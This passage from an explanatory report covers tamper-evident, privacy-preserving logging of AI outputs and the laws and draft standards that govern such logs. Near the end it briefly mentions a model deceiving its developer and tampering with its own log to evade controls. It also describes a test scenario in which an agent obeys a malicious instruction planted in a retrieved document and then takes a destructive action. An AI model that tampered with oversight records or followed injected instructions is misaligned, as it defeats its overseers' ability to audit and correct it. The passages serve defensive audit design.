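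Bare hashes also show which texts are identical. Someone who sees only the hashes of customers' ID numbers can count each person's conversations without guessing any of the ID numbers.

Inclusion proofs give customers hashes of other people's entries. To prove that an answer is entry 2 of a log, the insurer gives the customer the hash of entry 1, which may record a stranger's conversation. The customer can then test guesses about that conversation by hashing them and comparing the results. The other hashes in the proof reveal less because each covers at least two entries, and a guesser would have to get every entry it covers right.

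### Adding a salt

A salt is a secret random value that the computer hashes together with the text, as H(salt ‖ text). Anyone checking a guess at the text must also guess the salt. If the salt is 32 random bytes, there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, and no computer could try a meaningful fraction of them.

Each entry needs its own salt. If the whole log shared one, the first customer to check an entry would learn the salt and could start guessing what the other entries contain.

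The salt also needs a fixed length. If the insurer could choose a salt of any length, it could pick one ending in "not " and store the answer "covered". In September it could claim the salt was four characters shorter and the answer was "not covered". The hash would still match because the joined bytes would be the same. Requiring every salt to be exactly 32 bytes prevents this.

The customer must receive the salt in March, along with the signed receipt. Without the salt, the customer's lawyer would have the exact text but could not show that it matches the hash unless the insurer produced the salt.

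The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The EDPB considers bare hashes generally insufficient to keep personal data confidential on a public blockchain, and discusses encryption, salted or keyed hashes, and cryptographic commitments as better options. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, which can be the same for many entries.

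A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and some kinds hide the value even from someone with unlimited computing power. In a toy version, 1 stands for "covered" and 2 for "not covered". The insurer picks a secret number s, multiplies 2 to the power of the answer by 3 to the power of s, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23:

- Answer 1 with s = 5: 2 × 243 = 486, which leaves 3.
- Answer 2 with s = 9: 4 × 19,683 = 78,732, which also leaves 3.

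An outsider who sees the 3 can't tell which answer the insurer chose, because both fit. But an insurer that can work out the second secret number, 9, can switch its answer in September. Real systems use numbers so large that finding the secret one should be infeasible, but many rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind Valsorda suspects are weak. A log is supposed to stop the operator from changing its answers later, so a salted hash is the safer choice for now.

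### Erasing an entry while the chain still verifies

An operator can delete an entry's content without breaking the chain if the chain contains only salted hashes and a separate database contains the texts and salts. When a customer asks for erasure, the operator deletes the text and the salt and leaves the hash in place.

In the earlier toy log, the text of entry 2 corresponded to the number 45, and the chain value after it was 32. If the insurer destroys the text and keeps the 45, anyone can still compute 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 97. Every later entry also passes its check. The insurer has to destroy the salt as well, because anyone who had it could still test the two likely answers.

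Many operators have copies of their logs in backups, on write-once disks or with suppliers, and it is hard to delete an entry from all of them. They can instead encrypt each entry with its own key and later destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable. This method is known as cryptographic erasure. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million entries take up 32 megabytes, so an operator can keep them in one well-guarded place.

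The keys need backups too, since losing them by accident would make the log unreadable. If those backups are kept for 30 days, a key the operator destroys today can still be recovered for another month. The operator also can't prove to the customer that no other copy of the key exists.

Destroying an encryption key protects people less than deleting the text, because the encrypted copies still contain the whole conversation. The EDPB warns that they stay unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. A 32-byte hash is too short to contain a conversation, so breaking the hash function wouldn't bring the text back. The operator should delete the encrypted copies it can reach and rely on the destroyed key only for those it can't.

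The insurer could also use erasure to conceal an output, for example by destroying the salt for the 3 March entry in September and claiming that the customer had asked it to. To make this harder, the log can record each erasure as a new entry that gives the erased entry's number, the reason and the date. An erasure that the insurer anchored in June, before the flood, would be much more believable than one from the week after the claim. A customer who kept the text and salt could still show that they match the hash in the chain.

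The GDPR also lets people demand that organisations correct wrong data about them. The EDPB accepts that on a blockchain a later transaction can sometimes cancel an earlier one, though the earlier one stays visible. A correction entry could do the same in a log. The insurer shouldn't rewrite the entry of 3 March even if the assistant's answer was wrong, since the entry accurately records that answer.

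### Showing one entry and keeping the rest closed

An investigator usually needs a few entries, and sometimes only part of one. For example, a tribunal in a flood dispute might need the assistant's answer but not the remark about a husband's stroke in the customer's question. If the software hashes the question and the answer separately, each with its own salt, the customer can reveal the answer and its salt and give only the hash of the question. This works only if the question isn't in dispute.

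The Flight Recorder lets an operator open individual events. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, using a hierarchy of keys:

1. The operator has one master secret.
2. From the master secret and a batch's number, the software computes a key for that batch.
3. From the batch key and an event's identifier, it computes a key for that event.

The calculation doesn't work in reverse, so someone with an event key can't find the batch key or the key of any other event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys. The auditor decrypts each event, checks that the text matches the hash in the event's record, and follows the Merkle proof to the anchor on the blockchain.

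The protection fails if someone gets a key higher in the hierarchy. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can compute the keys of all 100 events in that batch. The master secret gives access to the whole log. They describe the scheme as suitable for cooperative audits, and suggest that future versions use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an event followed a policy without revealing its content.

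The hierarchy also makes erasure harder, because the software can recompute a destroyed event key from the batch key. To erase one person's event, the operator has to either delete the encrypted content from every copy or destroy the batch key and re-encrypt the other 99 events with new keys. Random, unrelated keys avoid this problem, but the operator has to store one for every event.

Anyone checking the log can see some of the record without a key, including the time and the name of the tool the agent used. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that such a check reveals nothing about the event's content. That holds only if nobody can guess the content, because the record includes a hash of the readable text, and anyone could hash a guess to see if it matches. An agent that only approves or rejects claims could produce very predictable text, so the recorder should add a salt before hashing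 it.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and adds each decision to a hash chain. The gateway encrypts the messages, the tool's inputs and the results with one master key. When someone asks for their data to be erased, it clears their encrypted content but leaves the row in the database, so the chain stays unbroken. This works only if the chain depends on something that remains in the row, such as a salted hash of the content.

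Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", but the gateway removes the encrypted text and keeps the key. Destroying the key would erase everyone's records. If an old backup still contains the encrypted text, anyone with the master key can read it. Kodathala assumes that the gateway's machine and its master key are safe.

In Sello, only the agent's owner can decrypt the receipts, and the owner can make all of them unreadable by destroying one key. Figuera points out that losing the key by accident has the same effect, and Sello's first version has no way to recover it.

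Sello's encryption leaves a readable header on each receipt, containing an identifier for the service that signed the receipt and a hash of the agent's authorization token. That hash is the same on every receipt for the same token, so someone reading the public log could see that one agent contacted a cancer clinic's service six times in a week, although the log wouldn't name the agent's owner.

| Design | To show one entry | To erase one entry | What one compelled key can open |
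|---|---|---|---|
| A random key for each entry | Hand over its key | Destroy its key | One entry |
| Flight Recorder | Hand over its key | Delete every encrypted copy | One batch, or the whole log with the master secret |
| aiAuthZ | The gateway decrypts it | Delete every encrypted copy | The whole log |
| Sello | The owner decrypts it | Not possible without losing the owner's other receipts | All of one owner's receipts |

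Separate random keys look best in this table, but they offer limited protection against a court, which can demand all the keys at once.

### Does destroying a key count as erasure?

European regulators haven't plainly said that encrypting or hashing outputs is enough to protect the people in them. According to the EDPB's guidelines, encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a salted hash while the salt exists. Once the operator deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text, provided the hash function remains secure, the salt was long and random, and nobody leaked it.

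If someone requests erasure, the EDPB wants the operator to make any personal data on the blockchain effectively anonymous by deleting whatever could reasonably help to identify the person. Destroying a salt or key could be enough if it has that effect, but the EDPB calls this difficult in practice. It recommends other tools if the operator doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity, and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules.

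Two passages in the guidelines are also hard to reconcile. In one, a keyed hash or a commitment is preferred if personal data has to go on a blockchain. A later one advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data there at all, because requests for erasure or correction are hard to grant.

Some people who commented on the draft guidelines asked the EDPB to recognise specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant. According to its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026), it treated these requests as misreadings of the draft and didn't grant them. Others questioned its interpretation of the duty to erase, argued that the permanence of a blockchain overrides the GDPR, or said that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". The EDPB also rejected the argument about permanence.

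Most AI logs are easier to handle than the blockchains in the EDPB's guidelines. The insurer keeps its hash chain on its own servers, so it can delete the texts and salts without asking anyone. The guidelines only partly cover chains that one organisation runs for itself, although the GDPR still applies to them. If the insurer anchors its log in public, it publishes only a top hash that covers many salted entries. That hash is very unlikely to identify anyone, but a regulator could still ask why a timestamp authority wouldn't have been enough.

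### Whose personal data is a hash?

A witness or timestamp authority that receives a hash can't tell whose conversation it came from, but the insurer can. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

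The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about this. A lower court annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* lists three main points:

- A person's opinions are information about that person.
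- Coded data isn't always personal data for someone who receives it without the means to identify people.
- The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data.

The ruling suggests that in the flood case, a salted hash could be personal data for the insurer, which has the text and salt, but not for the witness. The witness could then store the hash without taking on the GDPR's duties. The insurer should still tell its customers in March that it will share hashes of their conversations, because its duty to inform doesn't depend on what the witness can work out. An unsalted hash would be riskier, since a witness could guess its content in seconds.

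The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, also from July 2026, follow the ruling. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR itself, so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes this as redefining the law's core concept. The change would have made it easier for an operator to argue that a hash without its salt falls outside the GDPR.

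In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, rejected the change. It agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed the Commission's wording, and that the European Parliament still had to settle its position. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, has said the definition should stay as it is, according to Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Operators should therefore plan on the current definition, as the court interpreted it in 2025.

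The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, so the insurer could keep the disputed entry while the case continues. An organisation can also keep data that another law requires it to store, and some AI laws set minimum periods for keeping logs.

### When a court wants the logs

A log can be used for a purpose that neither the operator nor its users expected. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

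OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep them, along with chats from a temporary mode that doesn't save any history. The order didn't cover enterprise customers, or business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but a district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the chats already saved remained available for the case.

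In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The publishers had first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the dispute. Wang refused, noting that identifying details would be removed and that a court order limited who could see the chats. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

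The people who wrote those chats weren't parties to the case, and most had no reason to think a newspaper's lawyers might read their messages. Removing names and phone numbers protects them only partly. A neighbour could still identify a family from a message that mentions a husband's stroke, a ground-floor bedroom and last year's flood.

Cryptographic erasure would help only if it happened before such an order arrived. An operator can't hand over a conversation whose key it has already destroyed, but destroying keys after the order would violate it. A single master key would be worse for the operator, because whoever obtained it could open every conversation.

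To reduce exposure, an operator can keep the hashes for years and delete the texts after a short, fixed period, keeping disputed entries longer. Deleting on a published schedule also looks less like concealment than deleting one entry at a convenient time. But the period has to be long enough for disputes to surface. If the insurer had kept texts for only 90 days, it would have deleted the answer of 3 March at the start of June and would have had only a salted hash by September.

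## What do laws and standards require to be logged?

Privacy law gives operators a reason to delete conversations early, but other laws require them to keep some records for a minimum time. The best-known logging duty for AI, in the European Union's AI Act, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and police work. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, such as toys and lifts, that may contain AI as a safety component.

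The insurer's assistant probably falls outside both lists. The insurance entry in Annex III covers systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, while the assistant only answers questions about home policies. If so, the Act would not require the insurer to keep a log, although other laws might.

### What Article 12 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the wording. A high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, so the duty concerns what the system is able to record. The events have to be relevant to three purposes:

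- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to follow its performance after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it

The article sets no further logging requirements for most systems. It doesn't mention prompts, answers or model versions, so the provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant.

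Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, have a fixed minimum list of what they must be able to log: when each use started and ended, which database was searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the results. If police run such a system at a railway station for three hours and it scans 40,000 faces and reports 12 matches, the log must be able to show the hours, the watchlist, the 12 faces and the officers who checked them. It doesn't need to include the other 39,988 faces. Leaving them out protects the privacy of passers-by, but an investigator couldn't use this minimum log to find a wanted person whom the system had missed.

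### Six months

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

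The duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control. If a bank scores loan applicants with a service that runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier has the log and the bank may have nothing to keep. The Act lets regulators request access to the provider's logs, but these articles give the applicant no such right.

Six months is short for a dispute like the flood case. The log entry for the 3 March answer would have been six months old on 3 September, so even if the rule had applied, the insurer could have deleted it in the same month that it refused the claim. By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. An investigator in 2030 might therefore have documentation of how a system was designed in 2028 but no record of what it did.

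### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

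The provider then has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence. For example, an engineer couldn't swap the model or rewrite its instructions to see whether the fault went away until the provider had told the authorities. However, the rule covers only changes to the system and doesn't mention the log, and the provider has to notify the authorities but doesn't need their permission.

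### When the duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
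| Regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 50 and 73 are in later chapters, and Article 50's duties to mark AI-generated content already apply. However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so providers probably have little to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

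### Does Article 12 require tamper evidence?

The article contains nothing about integrity, alteration, hashes, signatures or where to store the log. A provider could meet its wording with an ordinary database table that any administrator can rewrite.

Companies that sell logging tools often suggest otherwise. Containment AI (2026) writes that the article asks for a log "in a form that can withstand evidentiary scrutiny", but that phrase doesn't appear in the article. OriginStamp, a timestamping company, calls traceability without integrity "legally meaningless", though it acknowledges that neither of the relevant standards is final.

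OriginStamp's argument is partly persuasive. Article 12 is meant to make a system's functioning traceable, and an altered log would mislead anyone trying to trace it. A regulator could therefore conclude that logs need some protection. But access control is also a form of protection, and it wouldn't stop the insurer's management from ordering an edit.

Two other articles of the Act relate indirectly to log tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover a company's own staff acting on its orders. Article 99 allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request. A provider that handed over a doctored log would risk that fine only if someone could show that the log was doctored.

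### Two unfinished standards

Standards may supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Following a standard is voluntary, but the EU can give it legal weight through a procedure described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission can have it listed in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Other companies can still comply in their own way, but they have to show that their method is good enough.

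In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC announced the first finished standard for the AI Act, on quality management (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). The two standards on logging are still drafts.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached the final draft stage that spring, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft.

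ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. The voting draft, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, uses all three words in its provisions on integrity.

| What the draft asks of the organisation | Strength | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify its integrity and confidentiality requirements | Shall | Decide that passwords and access rights are enough |
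| Record entries so that their integrity lasts | Should | Give a reason for not doing it |
| Check that nobody has tampered with the log | Can | Leave it out |

An organisation could therefore follow this draft without making its log tamper-evident, though the committee may have changed the wording since the vote. The draft does require logs to represent events accurately. It also requires the technical documentation to justify the accuracy of the timestamps and explain what happens when the log runs out of memory. The events that can trigger an entry include a user's request and its outcome, which would cover a customer's question about floods and the assistant's answer.

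*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's clause on storage. The organisation has to decide who can read, write and delete logs. Anyone outside who receives the logs has to guarantee their integrity and delete them when they are no longer needed. The deletion rule could make a second writer less useful, since an outside party with a full copy of the log might have to delete it before a dispute arose. A witness that holds only checkpoints would have less to delete.

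The other draft, prEN 18229-1, is European and was written for Article 12. It cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so the parts of ISO/IEC 24970 it relies on become requirements. CEN sent the draft to national bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists a 12-week comment period, which would have ended on 20 August.

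iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* is more demanding about traceability than the Act. The logs must make it possible to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The standard also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a log with missing entries would lack integrity even if nobody had edited it. It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. A log could therefore record that an approval was never given, which would help with the kind of omission that is hardest to prove.

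None of these definitions requires a hash chain or an outside checkpoint. If the standard adds such a rule, it would most naturally go in a clause titled "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", which the committee can still revise after reading the comments.

The European draft also requires providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. This works better than a fixed six months for damage that surfaces slowly, but the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those, so a refused insurance claim might not qualify.

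iTeh lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If CEN meets them, the Commission will have about six months to review both standards before the duties for sensitive uses begin. The earlier deadline was postponed because standards were late, and this schedule leaves little time for another delay.

### A draft that does require it

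The clearest wording on tamper evidence is in a 2026 Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF on authenticating and authorising AI agents. The draft, which has no legal force, describes a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) and states that audit records must be tamper-evident. These records cover details such as which agent acted, on whose behalf, what it tried to access and whether the system allowed it.

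Like the receipt formats by Farley and others, the AIMS document is only a draft, and even a finished IETF standard binds only those who adopt it. A company could make the requirement binding on its software supplier by writing it into their contract. It would also help if the contract said who must hold the checkpoints, because a supplier that kept a hash chain and its checkpoints on the same server could plausibly claim to meet the draft's wording and still be able to rebuild the whole chain.

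### What financial firms have to keep

Some older rules do regulate the integrity of records. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep trade records, ledgers and business messages, mostly for three or six years. From 1997, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

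In October 2022 the SEC added a second option. A firm may now use storage that allows changes if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail has to include:

- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action
- the identity of the person who did it, if applicable
- whatever else is needed to re-create the original

If the insurer had to follow this rule and an employee changed "covered" to "not covered" in September, the system would keep both answers, with a name and a date. The tribunal could then read the original answer, which a broken hash chain alone would not reveal.

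The weakness is that the firm runs the system that keeps the trail. The rule doesn't require hashes or outside checkpoints, and managers who wanted to cheat could tamper with the software. Write-once storage has a similar gap, because the firm could copy altered records onto a new disk and destroy the old one. Before 2022, each firm that kept its records electronically also had to appoint an outside party that could hand them to regulators. It may now name one of its own senior executives instead.

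US regulators have also penalized firms for failing to keep records. Since 2021 the SEC has collected more than a billion dollars in penalties from firms whose staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, where the official archive couldn't capture it. Those archives were incomplete even though nobody had altered them. In 2023 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's broker-dealer $4 million for permanently deleting about 47 million messages from early 2018, after a supplier had failed to apply the right retention setting. An AI operator that relies on a supplier for its logs could lose them in the same way.

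The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and many other financial companies since January 2025. Its detailed rules require them to protect logs against tampering and deletion, detect failures in the logging system and synchronise their clocks with a reliable source. An insurer covered by DORA is therefore already under a stricter duty than Article 12 of the AI Act would impose. But the insurer chooses which events to log and how long to keep the logs, based on its own view of the risks. DORA is mainly about cyberattacks and outages, and an insurer could probably comply without giving outsiders any way to check its log.

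The EU's rules for investment firms do more for the customer. Firms must record phone calls and messages about clients' orders, keep the records for at least five years and give clients a copy on request. If a firm corrects a record, the earlier version must remain easy to find. With a similar right to a copy, the flood customer could have requested one in March, before the insurer had any reason to change the answer.

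### Medicines and automated cars

In the United States, drug makers and laboratories that keep required records electronically must follow 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation. The records include test results, manufacturing data and electronic signatures. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of each entry, change and deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier value. If a technician changes a tablet's recorded strength from 94% to 96%, an inspector must be able to see both figures. Companies must also check that their systems can identify altered records.

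Part 11 requires an audit trail to be kept as long as the record it belongs to, and other rules set that period. Records for a batch of medicine must usually be kept for at least a year after the batch's expiry date.

In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would not normally enforce several Part 11 requirements, including the one on audit trails, although companies still had to meet the underlying rules on medicines. FDA warning letters have since criticised laboratories whose staff could switch off the audit trail or delete test results. An audit trail does not protect records from an administrator who can turn it off.

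UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver steering. Each must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, a reason. The recorder doesn't have to store camera images or the software's calculations. It is meant to show whether the driver or the system was in control, which is often the main question after a crash.

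The recorder stays in the car and overwrites its oldest entries when its memory fills up. Its data must survive a crash of a set severity. The regulation requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasure, and gives anti-tampering design as an example, but it doesn't require that every successful change be detectable. AI rules could copy the retention periods in Germany's Road Traffic Act. The German law sets six months for this kind of data, as the AI Act does for logs, but extends the period to three years if the car was in an accident.

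| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | How long | Must later changes show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI log, EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Provider or deployer, if it controls the log | At least six months | No |
| Broker-dealer records, SEC Rule 17a-4 | Trades, ledgers and business messages | The firm | Mostly three or six years | Yes, unless the storage prevents changes |
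| Medicines records, 21 CFR Part 11 | Test results, manufacturing data and signatures | The company or laboratory | Depends on other rules | Yes |
| Automated driving, UN Regulation 157 | When the system was in control and why that changed | The car | Until newer entries overwrite it | No, but the recorder must resist manipulation |

None of these rules relies on cryptographic proof that an outsider could check. They leave the record with the party it might incriminate, or in the car, and rely on inspectors, penalties and whistleblowers. That works better for a drug company that expects an FDA inspection than for an insurer facing one customer, who has no power to inspect its records. A hash chain with outside checkpoints would help the customer more, but it doesn't make the record-keeper preserve the original wording, as the older rules do. A good rule for AI logs would require both the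 hash chain with outside checkpoints and preservation of the original wording.

### US state laws on frontier models

California and New York have laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Neither requires developers to log what their models tell users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and, if they remove sensitive passages before publication, keep the full version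 for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. A wrong answer about flood insurance would not be an incident under either law.

To write such a report, a developer needs some record of what the model did, but these laws let the developer choose the form of that record. If a model deceived its developer by interfering with the log, the developer might not know there was anything to report.

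## How do such records help investigate an incident and find who was responsible?

An investigation starts when somebody notices that something went wrong, and this can be long after the event. In the flood dispute, it starts in September, when the customer contests the refused claim. The investigator, perhaps an auditor both sides accept, has to find out what the assistant told the customer, why it gave that answer, and who was responsible for the instructions behind it.

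The investigation has five steps. A seal, here a hash chain with checkpoints that someone outside the insurer holds, matters most in the first two. In the later steps, the investigator depends more on what the log entries contain.

| Step | In the flood dispute | How a seal helps |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Stop automatic deletion and copy the logs of the insurer and its model supplier | Nobody can swap the copies later without leaving a trace |
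| Verify them | Compare the entry of 3 March with a checkpoint from March | It exposes any later edit |
| Reconstruct the sequence | Put the question, the answer and any correction in order | It fixes the order within one log, but not between logs |
| Find the system's instructions and permissions | Read the instructions and policy documents it used on 3 March | Only if the entries include them |
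| Name who approved them | Find who released those instructions | Only if someone recorded the approval |

The investigator should first copy everything, and quickly, because software often deletes old entries on a schedule, the supplier may keep its copies for only a month, and an engineer who repairs the fault may overwrite the instructions that caused it. Hashing the copies and getting a timestamp for the hashes protects against a later accusation of changing the evidence. But a timestamp from September can't show whether anyone changed the log before then. For the earlier months, the investigator needs checkpoints from March or, if there are none, records that other people kept.

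### Searching a long log

An agent can take thousands of actions in one job, and investigators have to find the few that matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much the format of the log entries affects this search. They generated synthetic logs, planted faults in them and tried to trace the faults in all five versions of their Flight Recorder, from a plain log to the full system.

In one scenario, the agent retrieved a document containing a malicious instruction, and a destructive action followed. The researchers searched the text of the plain log for the guardrail check, the automatic test that should have stopped the action. The search returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for whoever had delegated the action returned 13 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.077).

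The structured versions store the guardrail and the delegating agent in separate fields. Searching those fields found the right entries and no others, a precision of 1.0, on all five questions in this scenario. The version with structured fields but no hash chain did as well as the full system, so the hash chain did not improve the search.

In another scenario, two organisations disagreed about whether one had authorised the other's agent. Every version of the log contained enough information to answer the question, but only the anchored version let an outsider check the answer without trusting either organisation.

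The researchers planted the faults and chose the questions themselves, and they compared their design with a plain log rather than a mature audit system. They warn against generalising the result. An investigator could read 79 entries in an afternoon, so the advantage would matter mainly in much larger logs.

### Three logs and four emails

Different teams often keep the evidence in separate logs. The email example by Zhao and colleagues shows how an auditor can combine them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Before looking at any record, Zhao and colleagues rewrite this statement so that records could show whether it is true. In the rewritten version, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must be covered by a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant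 before the email was sent.

The auditor gets logs from three systems. The agent records what it did, and the authorization server records the permissions it grants. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself.

| Email | Agent's log | Other logs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | The server approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the email | Complies |
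| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant | The gateway delivered it, and the server's complete log has no matching grant | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks a reference number | The server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | The gateway shows that it came from the agent's account, and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

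The first email complies because three separate records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Those times come from two computers, so the order could be wrong if their clocks were five seconds apart. However, the agent's entry names the grant, which suggests that the grant already existed.

The second email, to a press address, violates the policy because a click recorded by the agent's own interface doesn't count as a grant. This conclusion depends on the server's log being complete, since a missing entry could be a valid grant. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole of March, but it doesn't prove that the user never meant to send the document.

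The lost hour of logs may have included the approval for tx-31, so an auditor who reported a violation would be treating a missing record as a missing approval. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a separate failure.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. But no outsider holds a checkpoint, so someone could also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain. The auditor could determine who sent the email if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it.

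An "undecidable" verdict is useful because it shows the firm which record to keep next time. Zhao and colleagues wrote the example for teaching and haven't tested the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Questions a list of actions can't answer

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that even a complete, unaltered log of each action, its time and whether the system allowed it is not enough to answer some yes-or-no legal questions about an event. The paper gives four examples.

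| Question | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was of a protected kind, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have stepped in? | Who had the authority to stop the agent, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the message one agent sent drew on something another agent had read |
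| Was a delegated permission valid when the agent used it? | What the permission covered at that moment, and whether anyone had revoked it |

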